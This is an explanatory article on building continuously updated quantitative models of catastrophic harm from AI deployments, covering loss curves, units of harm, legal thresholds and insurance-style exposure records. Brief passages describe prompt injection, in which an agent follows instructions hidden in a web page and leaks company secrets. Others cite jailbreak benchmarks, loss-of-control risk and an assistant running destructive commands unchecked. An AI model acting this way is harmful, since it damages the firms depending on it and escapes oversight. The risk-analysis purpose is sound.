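# Continuously Updated Quantitative Models of Catastrophic Risk from AI Deployments

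## What a continuously updated risk model is and what it is for

A living risk model estimates how likely an AI system is to cause large harm and how severe that harm would be. The model has a defined process for revising its inputs and structure as the AI system or its surroundings change. Nuclear engineers have relied on quantitative risk models for decades, as have insurers, who use catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes. Quantitative models of harm from AI are more recent. Researchers have published a handful since 2025, and work on keeping them current has barely begun.

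Safety engineering gives "risk" a fixed meaning, based on the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, and divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A risk model belongs to the analysis stage, where an organisation estimates likelihood and consequences. At the evaluation stage, the organisation compares that estimate with the amount of risk it has decided to accept. Both figures must be in the same terms, but AI developers' safety policies generally include neither a risk estimate nor a figure for acceptable risk.

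### Thresholds on capability

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. METR, a non-profit that tests such systems, lists the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and puts capability thresholds first among the elements they share. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer would have to add safeguards. In biology, many developers set the threshold at the point where a model gives a non-expert substantial help towards a biological weapon.

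The frameworks do not estimate how much harm to expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without stating how much is meaningful. A developer that monitors only its own model will miss increases in risk from outside factors, such as more skilled attackers or the falling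 cost of getting dangerous performance out of the model. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring such factors.

Stelling and colleagues based these scores on documents, and a company may do more in private than it commits to in public. They wrote the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that builds quantitative risk models, so the criteria reflect its view of good practice. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. But anyone can read the frameworks and see that the probabilities are missing, whatever they think of the 65 criteria.

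Developers have a reason for working this way. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that a threshold set on risk measures risk directly, but considers it hard to implement reliably because future risks are complex and uncertain. Before release, a developer can test the model but not next year's criminals or the hospitals and banks they will attack. Whether a continuously updated risk model is worth the trouble depends on how well its maintainers can estimate those things.

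### One set of test scores, three levels of risk

An example with invented figures shows what a capability score leaves out. Suppose a developer ships a faulty update to an AI assistant. Each year, one user in ten asks the assistant to tidy a company's file store, and in one of every 1,000 requests it produces a command that would wipe the store. Users who have to run the command themselves notice the mistake 19 times out of 20. Half of the wiped stores have no usable backup, and each permanent loss costs $10,000. Without the AI, the users' own errors would permanently destroy one store per million users each year.

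| Per year | Ten users, who run the commands themselves | Ten million users, who run the commands themselves | Ten million users, and the assistant runs the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to tidy a store | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Destructive commands | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Destructive commands that someone or something runs | 0.00005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permanent losses | 0.000025 | 25 | 500 |
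| Average annual loss | $0.25 | $250,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Baseline | $0.10 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Uplift | $0.15 | $150,000 | $4,900,000 |

The AI model is the same in every column, so any test of it alone would give the same score in each. The average annual loss, which is the mean loss per year over all the events in the risk model, rises a millionfold with the number of users. It rises another twentyfold when the assistant gains a tool that lets it run commands.

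The table illustrates most of the terms used in risk modelling. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as the faulty update in this example, a dangerous capability or an outage at a provider. *Exposure* means the people, organisations, assets and services that the hazard could reach, and how heavily they depend on the system. In the example, it grows from one file store to a million. *Vulnerability* is the share of those exposed that are harmed when the hazard reaches them. When users check the assistant's commands, 25 of the 1,000 stores targeted by a destructive command are permanently lost, a vulnerability of 2.5%. When nobody checks, the vulnerability is 50%. The *risk pathway* is the sequence of steps from hazard to harm, each with its own probability or size. Here the steps are the request, the destructive command, its execution, the missing backup and the loss.

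The *baseline* is the estimated harm without the AI system, and *uplift* is the change from the baseline due to the system. Uplift can be negative. If the assistant prevented more user mistakes than it introduced, the last row of the table would show a saving. Reporting only total harm would attribute to the AI losses that people would have suffered anyway, and reporting only uplift would obscure the size of the total.

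Better testing would close part of this gap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what frontier systems can do depends on context, prompting and the tools they are connected to. An evaluator who retested the assistant and let it run commands would probably notice the danger in the third column. But no test of the assistant would reveal the move from the first column to the second, because the assistant has not changed.

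The terms have slightly different meanings for misuse than for accidents. The hazard is a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The exposed parties are the possible victims, many of whom have never used the AI system, and the number of users matters because some of them may be attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) makes mapping these pathways to harm a central step, working from broad catastrophic contexts down to specific outcomes where a model might be useful to an adversary.

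Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe capabilities as sources of risk that become risk only in combination with the behaviour of attackers and the weaknesses of real systems. For cyber attacks, they describe several ways the same AI system can add to harm. It can raise the chance that a single step of an attack succeeds, let an attacker make more attempts in the same time, enable novices to carry out attacks they could not have attempted before, and help coordinate the stages of a complicated operation. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, bears most directly on the success of single steps. Even a better benchmark will not measure how many novices will take up the opportunity, because that depends on people's choices.

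### Indices, incident counts, assessments and living models

Several kinds of publication present numbers about AI danger, and readers easily take one for another.

A capability index tracks what models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in 2023 models could complete only cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year of experience. In 2025 they began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require ten or more years. Some indices have "risk" in their names, such as the Risk Index that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, publishes on its AI Dashboard. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index draws on six tests for high-risk behaviours. It measures how models behave under test, but not how many people use them or how much harm a failure would cause.

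The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the most developed index of this type and most closely resembles a living risk model. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, launched it with a report for the third quarter of 2025. It covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia tests the models on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities and of safety. The safety benchmarks include measures of how often a model refuses harmful biological questions, how well it withstands 31 methods of tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, and how honest it is. Concordia uses the results to calculate a capability score, a safety score and, for each domain, a Risk Index.

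In the first report, the highest Risk Index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. Models that reason at length before answering scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. Concordia later announced a report for the first quarter of 2026 in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. That report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July 2026, and an update in August reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold".

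The platform is independent of the developers, gives everyone the same tests and runs on a regular schedule, as a living risk model would need to, but its Risk Index has no unit of harm. A 50% rise in the index does not mean 50% more deaths or dollars lost, or a 50% higher chance of a catastrophe, because the index is built on test scores and leaves out users, attackers and victims. The assistant in the table would therefore have the same index in all three columns. A severalfold rise is a good reason to examine the affected models more closely, but no one can convert it into an expected loss without the rest of the pathway.

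An incident count, by contrast, starts with harm that has already happened. Jackson and colleagues cite the MIT AI Incident Tracker as one source and explain why such counts are hard to use. Reporting is selective, and records often give no detail of the tools or abilities involved. It is also difficult to determine how much of the harm came from the AI and how much from the people using it. The common registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not mention AI's role, even where other sources confirm it. A more basic limit for catastrophes is that the count is zero, which over a few years is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

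One-off risk assessments can go much deeper than either, because an assessor may examine a single system with inside access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and development. But one-off assessments go out of date. An assessment of the file-store assistant at ten users would have been accurate at the time, but nothing in it would have required anyone to revisit it when the assistant reached ten million users.

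A living risk model would use test results to inform the probabilities along the pathway, incidents to check those probabilities, and past assessments to supply its structure. Its output would be expressed as harm over a stated period, for instance the probability that a year's losses exceed $1 billion. Its maintainers would also specify in advance which changes require them to revise it.

### Decisions the numbers could serve

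A developer deciding on a release could compare the expected harm with a tolerance it had set beforehand, separately for a trial with a thousand users and for a launch to everyone. It could also rank safeguards by how much harm each prevents. In the example, requiring confirmation before any destructive command might bring the $5 million most of the way back down to $250,000. A regulator could limit the yearly probability of a given harm and hold every developer to that limit, which would remain usable after models became too capable for a limit based on a test score to be meaningful. An insurer could use the model to price cover and decide how much to sell, which requires knowing the chance of a very bad year as well as the average.

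Some of these uses tolerate error better than others. Two models whose estimates of total losses differ tenfold may still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, and Jackson and colleagues consider that kind of agreement useful in itself. But an error that made an insurer's premium ten times too low would ruin the insurer.

### The state of the field in 2026

Most published AI risk models describe a single point in time. They follow one likely attack pathway and assume the defenders' posture, although in practice defenders adapt and attackers change their tactics. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals. SaferAI's six-step method breaks a scenario into how often attacks start, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A group centred on the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability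 of each depends on those that feed into it, to estimate whether a cyber threat crosses a set limit. Mathematically, both let modellers update the probabilities with new evidence, but somebody still has to collect that evidence and rerun the model.

There appears to be no publicly known model in operation that expresses its results in units of harm, uses live deployment data and covers several developers. A developer or an insurer may run something similar privately.

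*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) gives the fullest account of the obstacles. It draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, along with literature reviews and the organisers' later analysis. It covers only catastrophic misuse, in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some forms of loss of control. The organisers aimed to produce an ordered list of open questions, not to answer them or build a complete model.

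Participants concluded that the field is young and that no existing technique is adequate in its current form. They increasingly agreed that AI will need several risk models used together, since a model designed to show whether a system has crossed a limit may be poor at showing which safeguard works. They suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because modellers cover only a few of the very many possible scenarios. They considered validation and updating among the least developed parts of the work, and worried that modellers have too few resources to keep up with new risks.

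Members of both teams whose proposals the paper compares helped write it, so its support for more quantitative modelling is unsurprising, and their admission that nobody has yet shown such a model to be accurate carries more weight. Jackson and colleagues consider the most important near-term task to be setting up institutional arrangements that let people build, check and revise these models repeatedly, without waiting for every technical question to be settled.

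## Choosing the unit of harm: deaths, money or downtime

OpenAI's definition of severe harm accepts either mass casualties or economic losses, so anyone building a risk model has to add up very different events, such as a cloud outage that kills nobody and a pandemic that kills millions. Modellers can compare these only after choosing a common unit. They also need a statistic to summarise the results, and a poor choice of unit or statistic can hide the worst event.

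### What each unit leaves out

Deaths can be compared across countries without being converted into money. But a count of deaths gives almost no weight to economic collapse. An attack that wiped the records of every bank in a country might kill nobody that week, and investigators would struggle to trace later deaths from lost wages and closed clinics back to it. Modellers also need a rule for deciding which deaths to attribute to an incident. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment of the gravest risks to the country, counts fatalities directly attributable to the incident. It has a separate scale for casualties, which include illness and effects on mental health.

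Money covers more kinds of harm, but a total in dollars means little until the modeller states whose losses it includes. An insurer counts the claims it must pay. A company counts damage to its own operations and what it owes to people it has harmed, while a finance ministry counts lost output. These totals can differ enormously for the same event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP. This scenario requires the damage to set off an economic slowdown, which insurers then worsen by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after 11 September 2001. Many of the paper's contributors work in insurance and have an interest in the conclusion, but direct damage and lost output are different quantities whatever the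 true multiple is.

Adding the tallies together would count some losses twice, since a factory's lost sales appear both in its insurance claim and in GDP. GDP can also miss theft, because a victim can lose $1 billion while national output barely changes. Measuring harm in money gives less weight to harm in poor countries, where the same injury destroys less income.

Downtime suits failures that interrupt a service without permanently breaking anything, such as an outage at an AI provider. Hours alone are a poor measure, so the modeller has to weight them by the service lost and the number of people who lost it:

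Weighted downtime = service weight × people affected × hours, summed over all services

Suppose one incident leaves ten million people without a writing assistant for five hours, and another leaves one million people unable to make emergency calls for five hours. The first causes 50 million person-hours of downtime and the second causes 5 million. If an hour without emergency calls matters 100 times as much as an hour without the assistant, the second incident ranks higher, with a weighted total of 500 million against 50 million. The factor of 100 is a value judgement, like a price on a life.

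The weight should probably also rise with duration. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the impact of a water outage depends on how many people it affects and how long it lasts. Water tankers and bottled water may keep hospitals and schools open for a time. An outage that lasts weeks, or reaches hundreds of thousands of customers, could overwhelm these supplies and lead officials to consider evacuation. In the 2026 edition, officials raised the impact of water failure to catastrophic, the highest level, after further analysis pointed to much greater effects on essential services than expected.

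Even a well-weighted measure of downtime misses any harm that leaves the service running. Thieves can copy a company's secrets without interrupting its work, and an AI medical assistant can recommend the wrong doses while staying online.

### From a list of events to a loss curve

Insurers' catastrophe models start from a list of possible events. Each event has a *frequency*, λ, which is the expected number of occurrences per year, and a *severity*, s, which is the loss when it occurs. If an event is equally likely to occur at any time, regardless of when it last occurred, the probability of at least one occurrence in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). A frequency of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance. For rare events, the frequency and the probability are almost equal.

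The *average annual loss* is the sum of frequency times severity over all the events:

Average annual loss = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λₙsₙ

An *exceedance curve* gives, for each size of loss x, the probability that a year's total loss L is larger:

EP(x) = P(L > x)

The *probable maximum loss* is one point on that curve. For a return period of T years, such as 100 or 250, it is the smallest loss x for which EP(x) ≤ 1/T. Despite the name, larger losses can and do occur. "1 in 100 years" means a 1% chance in any one year, so the event could happen twice in a decade.

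These measures can give very different results. Suppose a model contains three independent events involving AI: an outage at a provider, a large cyber attack and a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen.

| Event | Frequency per year | Loss | Deaths | Contribution to average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | 0.1 | $5 billion | 0 | $0.5 billion (12.5%) |
| Cyber attack | 0.02 | $50 billion | 0 | $1 billion (25%) |
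| Engineered pandemic | 0.0005 | $5 trillion | 5 million | $2.5 billion (62.5%) |

The average annual loss is $4 billion, and most of it comes from the pandemic, even though the pandemic is 200 times less likely than the outage. Expected deaths are 2,500 a year (0.0005 × 5 million), all from the pandemic. Neither average resembles an actual year. Nothing on the list happens in about 89 years out of 100, and nobody dies in roughly 1,999 out of 2,000.

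The exceedance curve for the same events falls in steps:

| A year's loss larger than | Probability | About one year in |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 11.4% | 9 |
| $5 billion | 2.5% | 40 |
| $49 billion | 2.0% | 49 |
| $50 billion | 0.26% | 390 |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% | 2,000 |

The chance of a loss above $49 billion is 2%, and the chance of one above $50 billion is well under 1%, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $50 billion. The 1-in-250-year loss is also $50 billion, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss is only $55 billion, which is the cyber attack and one outage in the same year. Removing the pandemic from the list would not change any of these three figures.

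The average annual loss and the 1-in-100-year loss also respond very differently to error. Nobody has a record of engineered pandemics from which to estimate a frequency, so suppose the 0.0005 is too low or too high by a factor of ten. If the true figure is 0.005, the average annual loss is $26.5 billion, and if it is 0.00005, the average is $1.75 billion. The 1-in-100-year loss is $50 billion in both cases. The average depends mostly on the number the modeller knows least about. Losses at longer return periods can change abruptly, since raising the frequency from 0.0005 to 0.005 raises the 1-in-250-year loss from $50 billion to $5 trillion.

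Which statistic to use depends on who bears the loss. An insurer whose contracts cap its payments may reasonably plan around the 1-in-100-year loss. A government has to deal with losses beyond the cap, so that figure is not enough for it. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is more useful, and here it is about $300 billion, six times the 1-in-100-year loss. The best option is to publish the loss curve up to the rarest event in the model, along with the average annual loss with and without that event and, in a separate column, expected deaths.

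### One figure or several

Converting deaths and downtime into money would let modellers produce a single curve. Someone choosing between a safeguard against outages and one against pathogens has to trade money against lives anyway, and stating the exchange rate at least lets other people criticise it. A single figure also lets people compare a safeguard's benefit with its cost.

The exchange rate between lives and money can dominate the result. At $1 million per life, the pandemic in the example costs $10 trillion and the average annual loss rises from $4 billion to $6.5 billion. At $10 million per life, the pandemic costs $55 trillion and the average rises to $29 billion, about 95% of it from the pandemic. Economists usually derive such values from what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their own risk of dying. Applying these values to five million people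 dying together, when the survivors may not have a functioning economy, is a large extrapolation. A single converted total also hides who suffered, and readers cannot undo the conversion from that number alone.

Often the decision does not require agreement on the dollar value of a life. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. The first eliminates the outage and the cyber attack, which saves $1.5 billion a year. The second halves the frequency of the pandemic, which saves $1.25 billion and 1,250 expected lives a year. The first saves $250 million more, which is $200,000 for each expected life the second saves. Anyone who values a life at more than $200,000 should therefore choose the pandemic safeguard, whether their figure is $1 million or $10 million.

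So it makes sense to keep deaths, money and downtime separate inside the model and convert between them only at the end, for a particular decision, with the break-even rate shown. Some rankings will remain unresolved, but that seems better than resolving them with a conversion rate that nobody defended.

### Lines in law and official practice

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has become the main American reference for what counts as catastrophic. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in causing property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;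 carries out a cyber attack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that used this definition would leave out a lot of harm. The definition covers intangible property but does not mention lost output or interrupted services. The $5 billion outage in the example would probably not count, because an outage is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. The $50 billion cyber attack would count if the AI system acted without meaningful oversight, but apparently not if a criminal directed the system throughout. The single-incident rule also excludes a thousand separate frauds of $10 million each, totalling $10 billion.

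California and New York both changed their thresholds during drafting. An earlier version of California's bill, analysed by the State Assembly, set the threshold at more than 100 people and referred to "damage to rights in money or property". *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the threshold in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at that time as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, though the bill also counted serious injuries. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the article containing that threshold and substituted California's definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier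 AI Models* (2026).

Britain's National Risk Register grades harm on a scale instead of setting a single threshold, as the American statutes do. Officials score each risk from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions of impact, including human welfare, essential services and economic damage, and combine the scores. In the 2025 edition, the top band begins above 1,000 deaths, above 2,000 casualties or at tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. Trout and colleagues place their boundary between ordinary and societal-scale catastrophes at $50 billion. They argue that losses ordinary insurance can't cover will require arrangements such as a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

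| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | $20 million |
| RAISE before amendment | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion in damages | $10 million |
| National Risk Register 2025, top band | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | About £10 million |
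| Trout and colleagues | None in this comparison | $50 billion | Not applicable |

The last column divides the money half of each threshold by the deaths half. No legislature has presented the result as a price on a life, but anyone who treats the two halves as equally bad has accepted a price of this kind. In the British register, the implied price rises from about £1 million per death at the lower edge of level 1 to about £10 million at the lower edge of level 5, because the cost bands grow tenfold at each level and the fatality bands grow only about fivefold.

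None of these thresholds sets an acceptable level of risk. SB 53 specifies how large a harm must be but gives no probability beyond "foreseeable and material", so two developers could apply it to the same model and disagree without either misreading it. California's annual review of definitions covers which models and developers count as frontier ones, but not the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The British register does give the likelihood that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" occurs at least once. For most risks this is a single point, where an exceedance curve would give many. The period is two years for malicious risks and five for accidents and natural hazards, so a 5% score means about 2.5% a year for a cyber attack and 1% a year for a flood. A modeller who copied the scores unadjusted would understate attacks relative to accidents.

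The top band has no upper limit either, so the cyber attack and the pandemic in the example would both receive the highest score for economic cost, although one costs 100 times as much as the other. This matters a great deal when calculating an average annual loss, but it may not matter much for planning ambulances and shelters, because the response to both would already be at full capacity.

### Frequency-fatality curves

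Safety engineers show severity and likelihood together on a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, which plots the frequency F of events that kill N or more people. It is an exceedance curve for deaths, with frequency on the vertical axis instead of probability. Both axes use logarithmic scales so that accidents with one death and those with thousands fit on the same chart.

A regulator can then draw a limit across the chart and require the curve to stay below it. The slope of the limit determines how much rarer larger accidents must be. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, which Dutch regulators have used for hazardous plants, it must be a hundred times rarer. A slope steeper than −1 implies that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

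Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if a single major industrial activity would cause one more often than once in 5,000 years. SB 53 happens to use almost the same number of people, with no frequency beside it. Extending the British limit with a slope of −1 gives a maximum frequency for an event with five million deaths:

(1 / 5,000) × (50 / 5,000,000) = 0.000000002 a year

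That is once in 500 million years, and the pandemic in the example is 250,000 times more frequent. The regulator never intended the limit for events of that size, and no evidence available to an AI modeller could confirm a frequency so low. The calculation still shows how strict ordinary industrial standards become when applied to the harms that AI developers discuss in their safety policies. A limit for one chemical plant also cannot simply be applied to each AI developer, because if ten developers each use their full allowance, the public faces ten times the intended risk.

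### Absolute and marginal risk

The figures in the example are absolute because they include harm that would have happened without the AI system. Suppose engineered pandemics would have a frequency of 0.0004 a year with no AI, and the system raises this to 0.0005. The absolute risk is then 2,500 expected deaths a year, and the marginal risk, or uplift, is 500. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the marginal figure, but a health ministry deciding how much vaccine capacity to build needs the absolute one, since patients need treatment whether or not the system helped the attacker.

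The marginal figure depends on the modeller's choice of baseline. If each developer compares its new model with the models already on sale, small increases can add up without any developer exceeding a limit. Suppose baseline cyber losses are $10 billion a year and ten successive releases each add 10% to the losses before them. Every developer could truthfully report a marginal increase of 10%, and annual losses would reach about $26 billion.

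SB 53 rules out part of this approach. It excludes the risk from information that a frontier model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore subtract the risk from information an attacker could find in a library, but not from information available only from another company's model. The exclusion covers only information, and much of the danger from newer systems comes from the actions they take.

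Because uplift can be negative, a benefit in one area can hide a harm in another. In the example, the system's contribution to the pandemic adds 0.0001 × $5 trillion, or $500 million, to the average annual loss. If the same system helps defenders prevent $600 million a year in outages and cyber attacks, its net uplift is −$100 million, and the release appears to make the world safer even though the pandemic has become 25% more frequent and expected deaths have risen by 500 a year. Modellers who report uplift therefore need to give it at each point on the exceedance curve, and in deaths as well as dollars.

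## Measuring who and what is exposed

The $5 billion loss from a provider outage in the last example was an assumption. To calculate it, a modeller has to know which firms use the provider, what they use it for and how much of that work they could do another way. Property insurers face similar questions about hurricanes. Their catastrophe models keep the storm, the buildings and the insurance contracts in separate parts, so modellers can correct one part without rebuilding the others.

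### One hurricane, from simulation to claim

*Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future*, an article by Saleh from the risk-modelling company Moody's, divides a catastrophe model into five parts: an event set, a hazard component, exposure, vulnerability and a financial module. A hypothetical hurricane shows how they fit together.

The event set is a library of simulated and historical storms. One of these storms comes ashore near a particular town and has a frequency of 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years. The hazard component calculates the conditions it produces at each address, with gusts of 60 metres per second on the coast and 45 inland. The exposure data are the insurer's records of the houses it covers, each of which would cost $300,000 to rebuild. The vulnerability component is a curve that relates wind speed to damage for a given type of building. The financial module applies the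 policy terms, here a $10,000 deductible that each owner pays before the insurer pays anything.

| | Coast | Inland |
|---|---|---|
| Peak gust | 60 m/s | 45 m/s |
| Houses | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost to rebuild them all | $300 million | $900 million |
| Average damage | 30% | 5% |
| Total damage | $90 million | $45 million |
| Insurer's payment | $80 million | $15 million |

The storm does $135 million of damage, of which the insurer pays $95 million. Multiplied by the storm's annual frequency, that payment adds $190,000 to the insurer's average annual loss. Running every storm in the library through the same steps produces the exceedance curve.

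The calculation assumes that every inland house suffers the same $15,000 of damage. If the storm instead destroyed 150 inland houses and left the other 2,850 undamaged, the damage would still total $45 million, but the insurer would pay $43.5 million of it, because only 150 owners would pay a deductible. Modellers therefore need the spread of damage at each wind speed as well as the average.

Errors in the exposure records matter just as much. After the 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles County, Moody's used image analysis to tell homes from sheds and garages on the same plot. Fire had often destroyed the outbuildings and left the home standing, so an insurer that counted every burnt structure as a house would have overestimated its losses. Records of AI use can lead to a similar mistake, since an account with an AI provider may be used for a student's experiment or a bank's payment system.

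### Shared technology in place of location

Cyber insurers look for shared technology instead of shared location, because a faulty update damages firms that run the same software wherever they are. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes how CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, does this. The large events in its catalogue have four components: a threat actor, the actor's methods, a single point of failure and the impacts. A single point of failure is a technology that many firms depend on, such as a cloud service. Modellers use it to identify which firms would suffer losses together, as they use a hurricane's track to identify which houses would be damaged together.

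In the best-known recent case, which was an accident, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers on 19 July 2024. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran operations at airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which monitors and insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion directly, and that cyber insurance would cover 10% to 20% of it. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion.

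Billions were lost but perhaps only one billion was insured, because cyber policies have limits and usually pay for downtime only after a waiting period of several hours. The financial module accounts for these terms. CyberCube's range is more worrying for anyone modelling AI, because the top is nearly four times the bottom even though the event had already happened and its cause was public. The hard part was presumably working out whose machines had crashed, how much depended on them and what each policy covered.

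The five parts carry over to AI with some changes:

| Part | Hurricane | Cyber event | AI event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | Simulated storms | Outages, faulty updates, attacks | Outages, faulty model versions, withdrawals, misuse |
| Hazard | Wind speed at each address | Which systems fail and for how long | Hours without service, or the rate and type of harmful actions |
| Exposure | Buildings and their value | Firms that rely on the technology | Firms and people that rely on the AI system, or that someone could attack with it |
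| Vulnerability | Damage at each wind speed | Share of operations lost | Share harmed despite human checks and defences |
| Financial module | Deductibles and limits | Waiting periods and limits | Waiting periods, limits and exclusions for AI |

A list of AI events has to include some in which no system fails. According to Laux and colleagues, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026, and the model returned on 1 July with new guardrails. A firm that had moved its work to Fable 5 would have lost the service for weeks even though the model was working as designed.

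The single point of failure may also lie outside the model. Laux and colleagues divide the AI supply chain into eight layers, from the machines that make chips to the applications that office workers use. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. They also cite a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. A firm's backup model from a second provider may run on the same cloud as its main model, so the firm's exposure record should name the cloud and the application as well as the model.

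### What an exposure record should contain

A property insurer records the address, construction and value of each building. An equivalent record for an AI deployment needs at least eight fields.

| Field | Why it matters | Where it could come from | What is public now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Firms with the same provider can fail together | Contracts, scans of a firm's public systems | Survey estimates of market share |
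| Model and version | A flaw may affect only one version | Provider's logs | Release and retirement dates, but not who runs which version |
| Usage volume | More tasks mean more chances of harm | Provider's billing records and logs | Totals and growth rates from some providers |
| Sector | The same error costs more in a hospital than in a shop | Insurance applications, business registers | Estimates of spending by industry |
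| Tool permissions | They limit what the system can damage | The firm's access settings | Almost nothing about individual firms |
| Degree of autonomy | It determines whether people see an action before it takes effect | Audits and questionnaires | Survey estimates of how many deployments are agents |
| Human checks | Reviewers catch some mistakes | Records of approvals and overrides | Almost nothing about individual firms |
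| Fallback | It limits the loss from an outage | Tests of switching to the backup | General statements, without figures |

Insurers need a scale of autonomy that they would all apply in the same way. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, proposes five levels. Assistive systems only produce text or code. Tool-enabled copilots can look things up and prepare actions, but a person approves anything important. Autonomous digital agents carry out transactions and change files themselves. The fourth level is groups of agents that delegate work to one another, and the fifth is agents that control physical equipment such as vehicles or industrial machinery. Zhu argues that an insurer should ask what authority a firm has delegated, who must approve an action beforehand and which systems the AI may modify. The same model is a modest risk as a drafting aid and a much larger one inside a payment system.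 The risk from the file-store assistant likewise grew once it could run its own commands.

A full list of an agent's permissions could be long, but a few yes-or-no questions would capture much of the danger. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: to process untrusted input, to read private data, and to communicate externally or make significant changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious web page, follow instructions hidden in it and send a company's secrets to the page's author. Recording which of these powers each agent has would at least let an insurer count the deployments open to this kind of attack.

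Much of this information is hard to see from outside a firm. Laux and colleagues note that an external scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but cannot easily show what for. Questionnaires can supply some of this information, but the answers go out of date quickly, and Laux and colleagues expect even well-intentioned answers to be wrong or incomplete. They conclude that insurers will need to observe firms frequently from the inside, with the firms' consent. CyberCube sells risk data to insurers and would benefit from that arrangement, but the difficulty of measuring AI use from outside seems real.

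Firms may not know all of their AI suppliers. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a market report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that 27% of company spending on AI applications starts with individual users rather than central purchasing. The share may be close to 40% when it includes employees who pay for tools with their own cards. A finance department asked to list the firm's AI suppliers would probably miss some of those behind these purchases.

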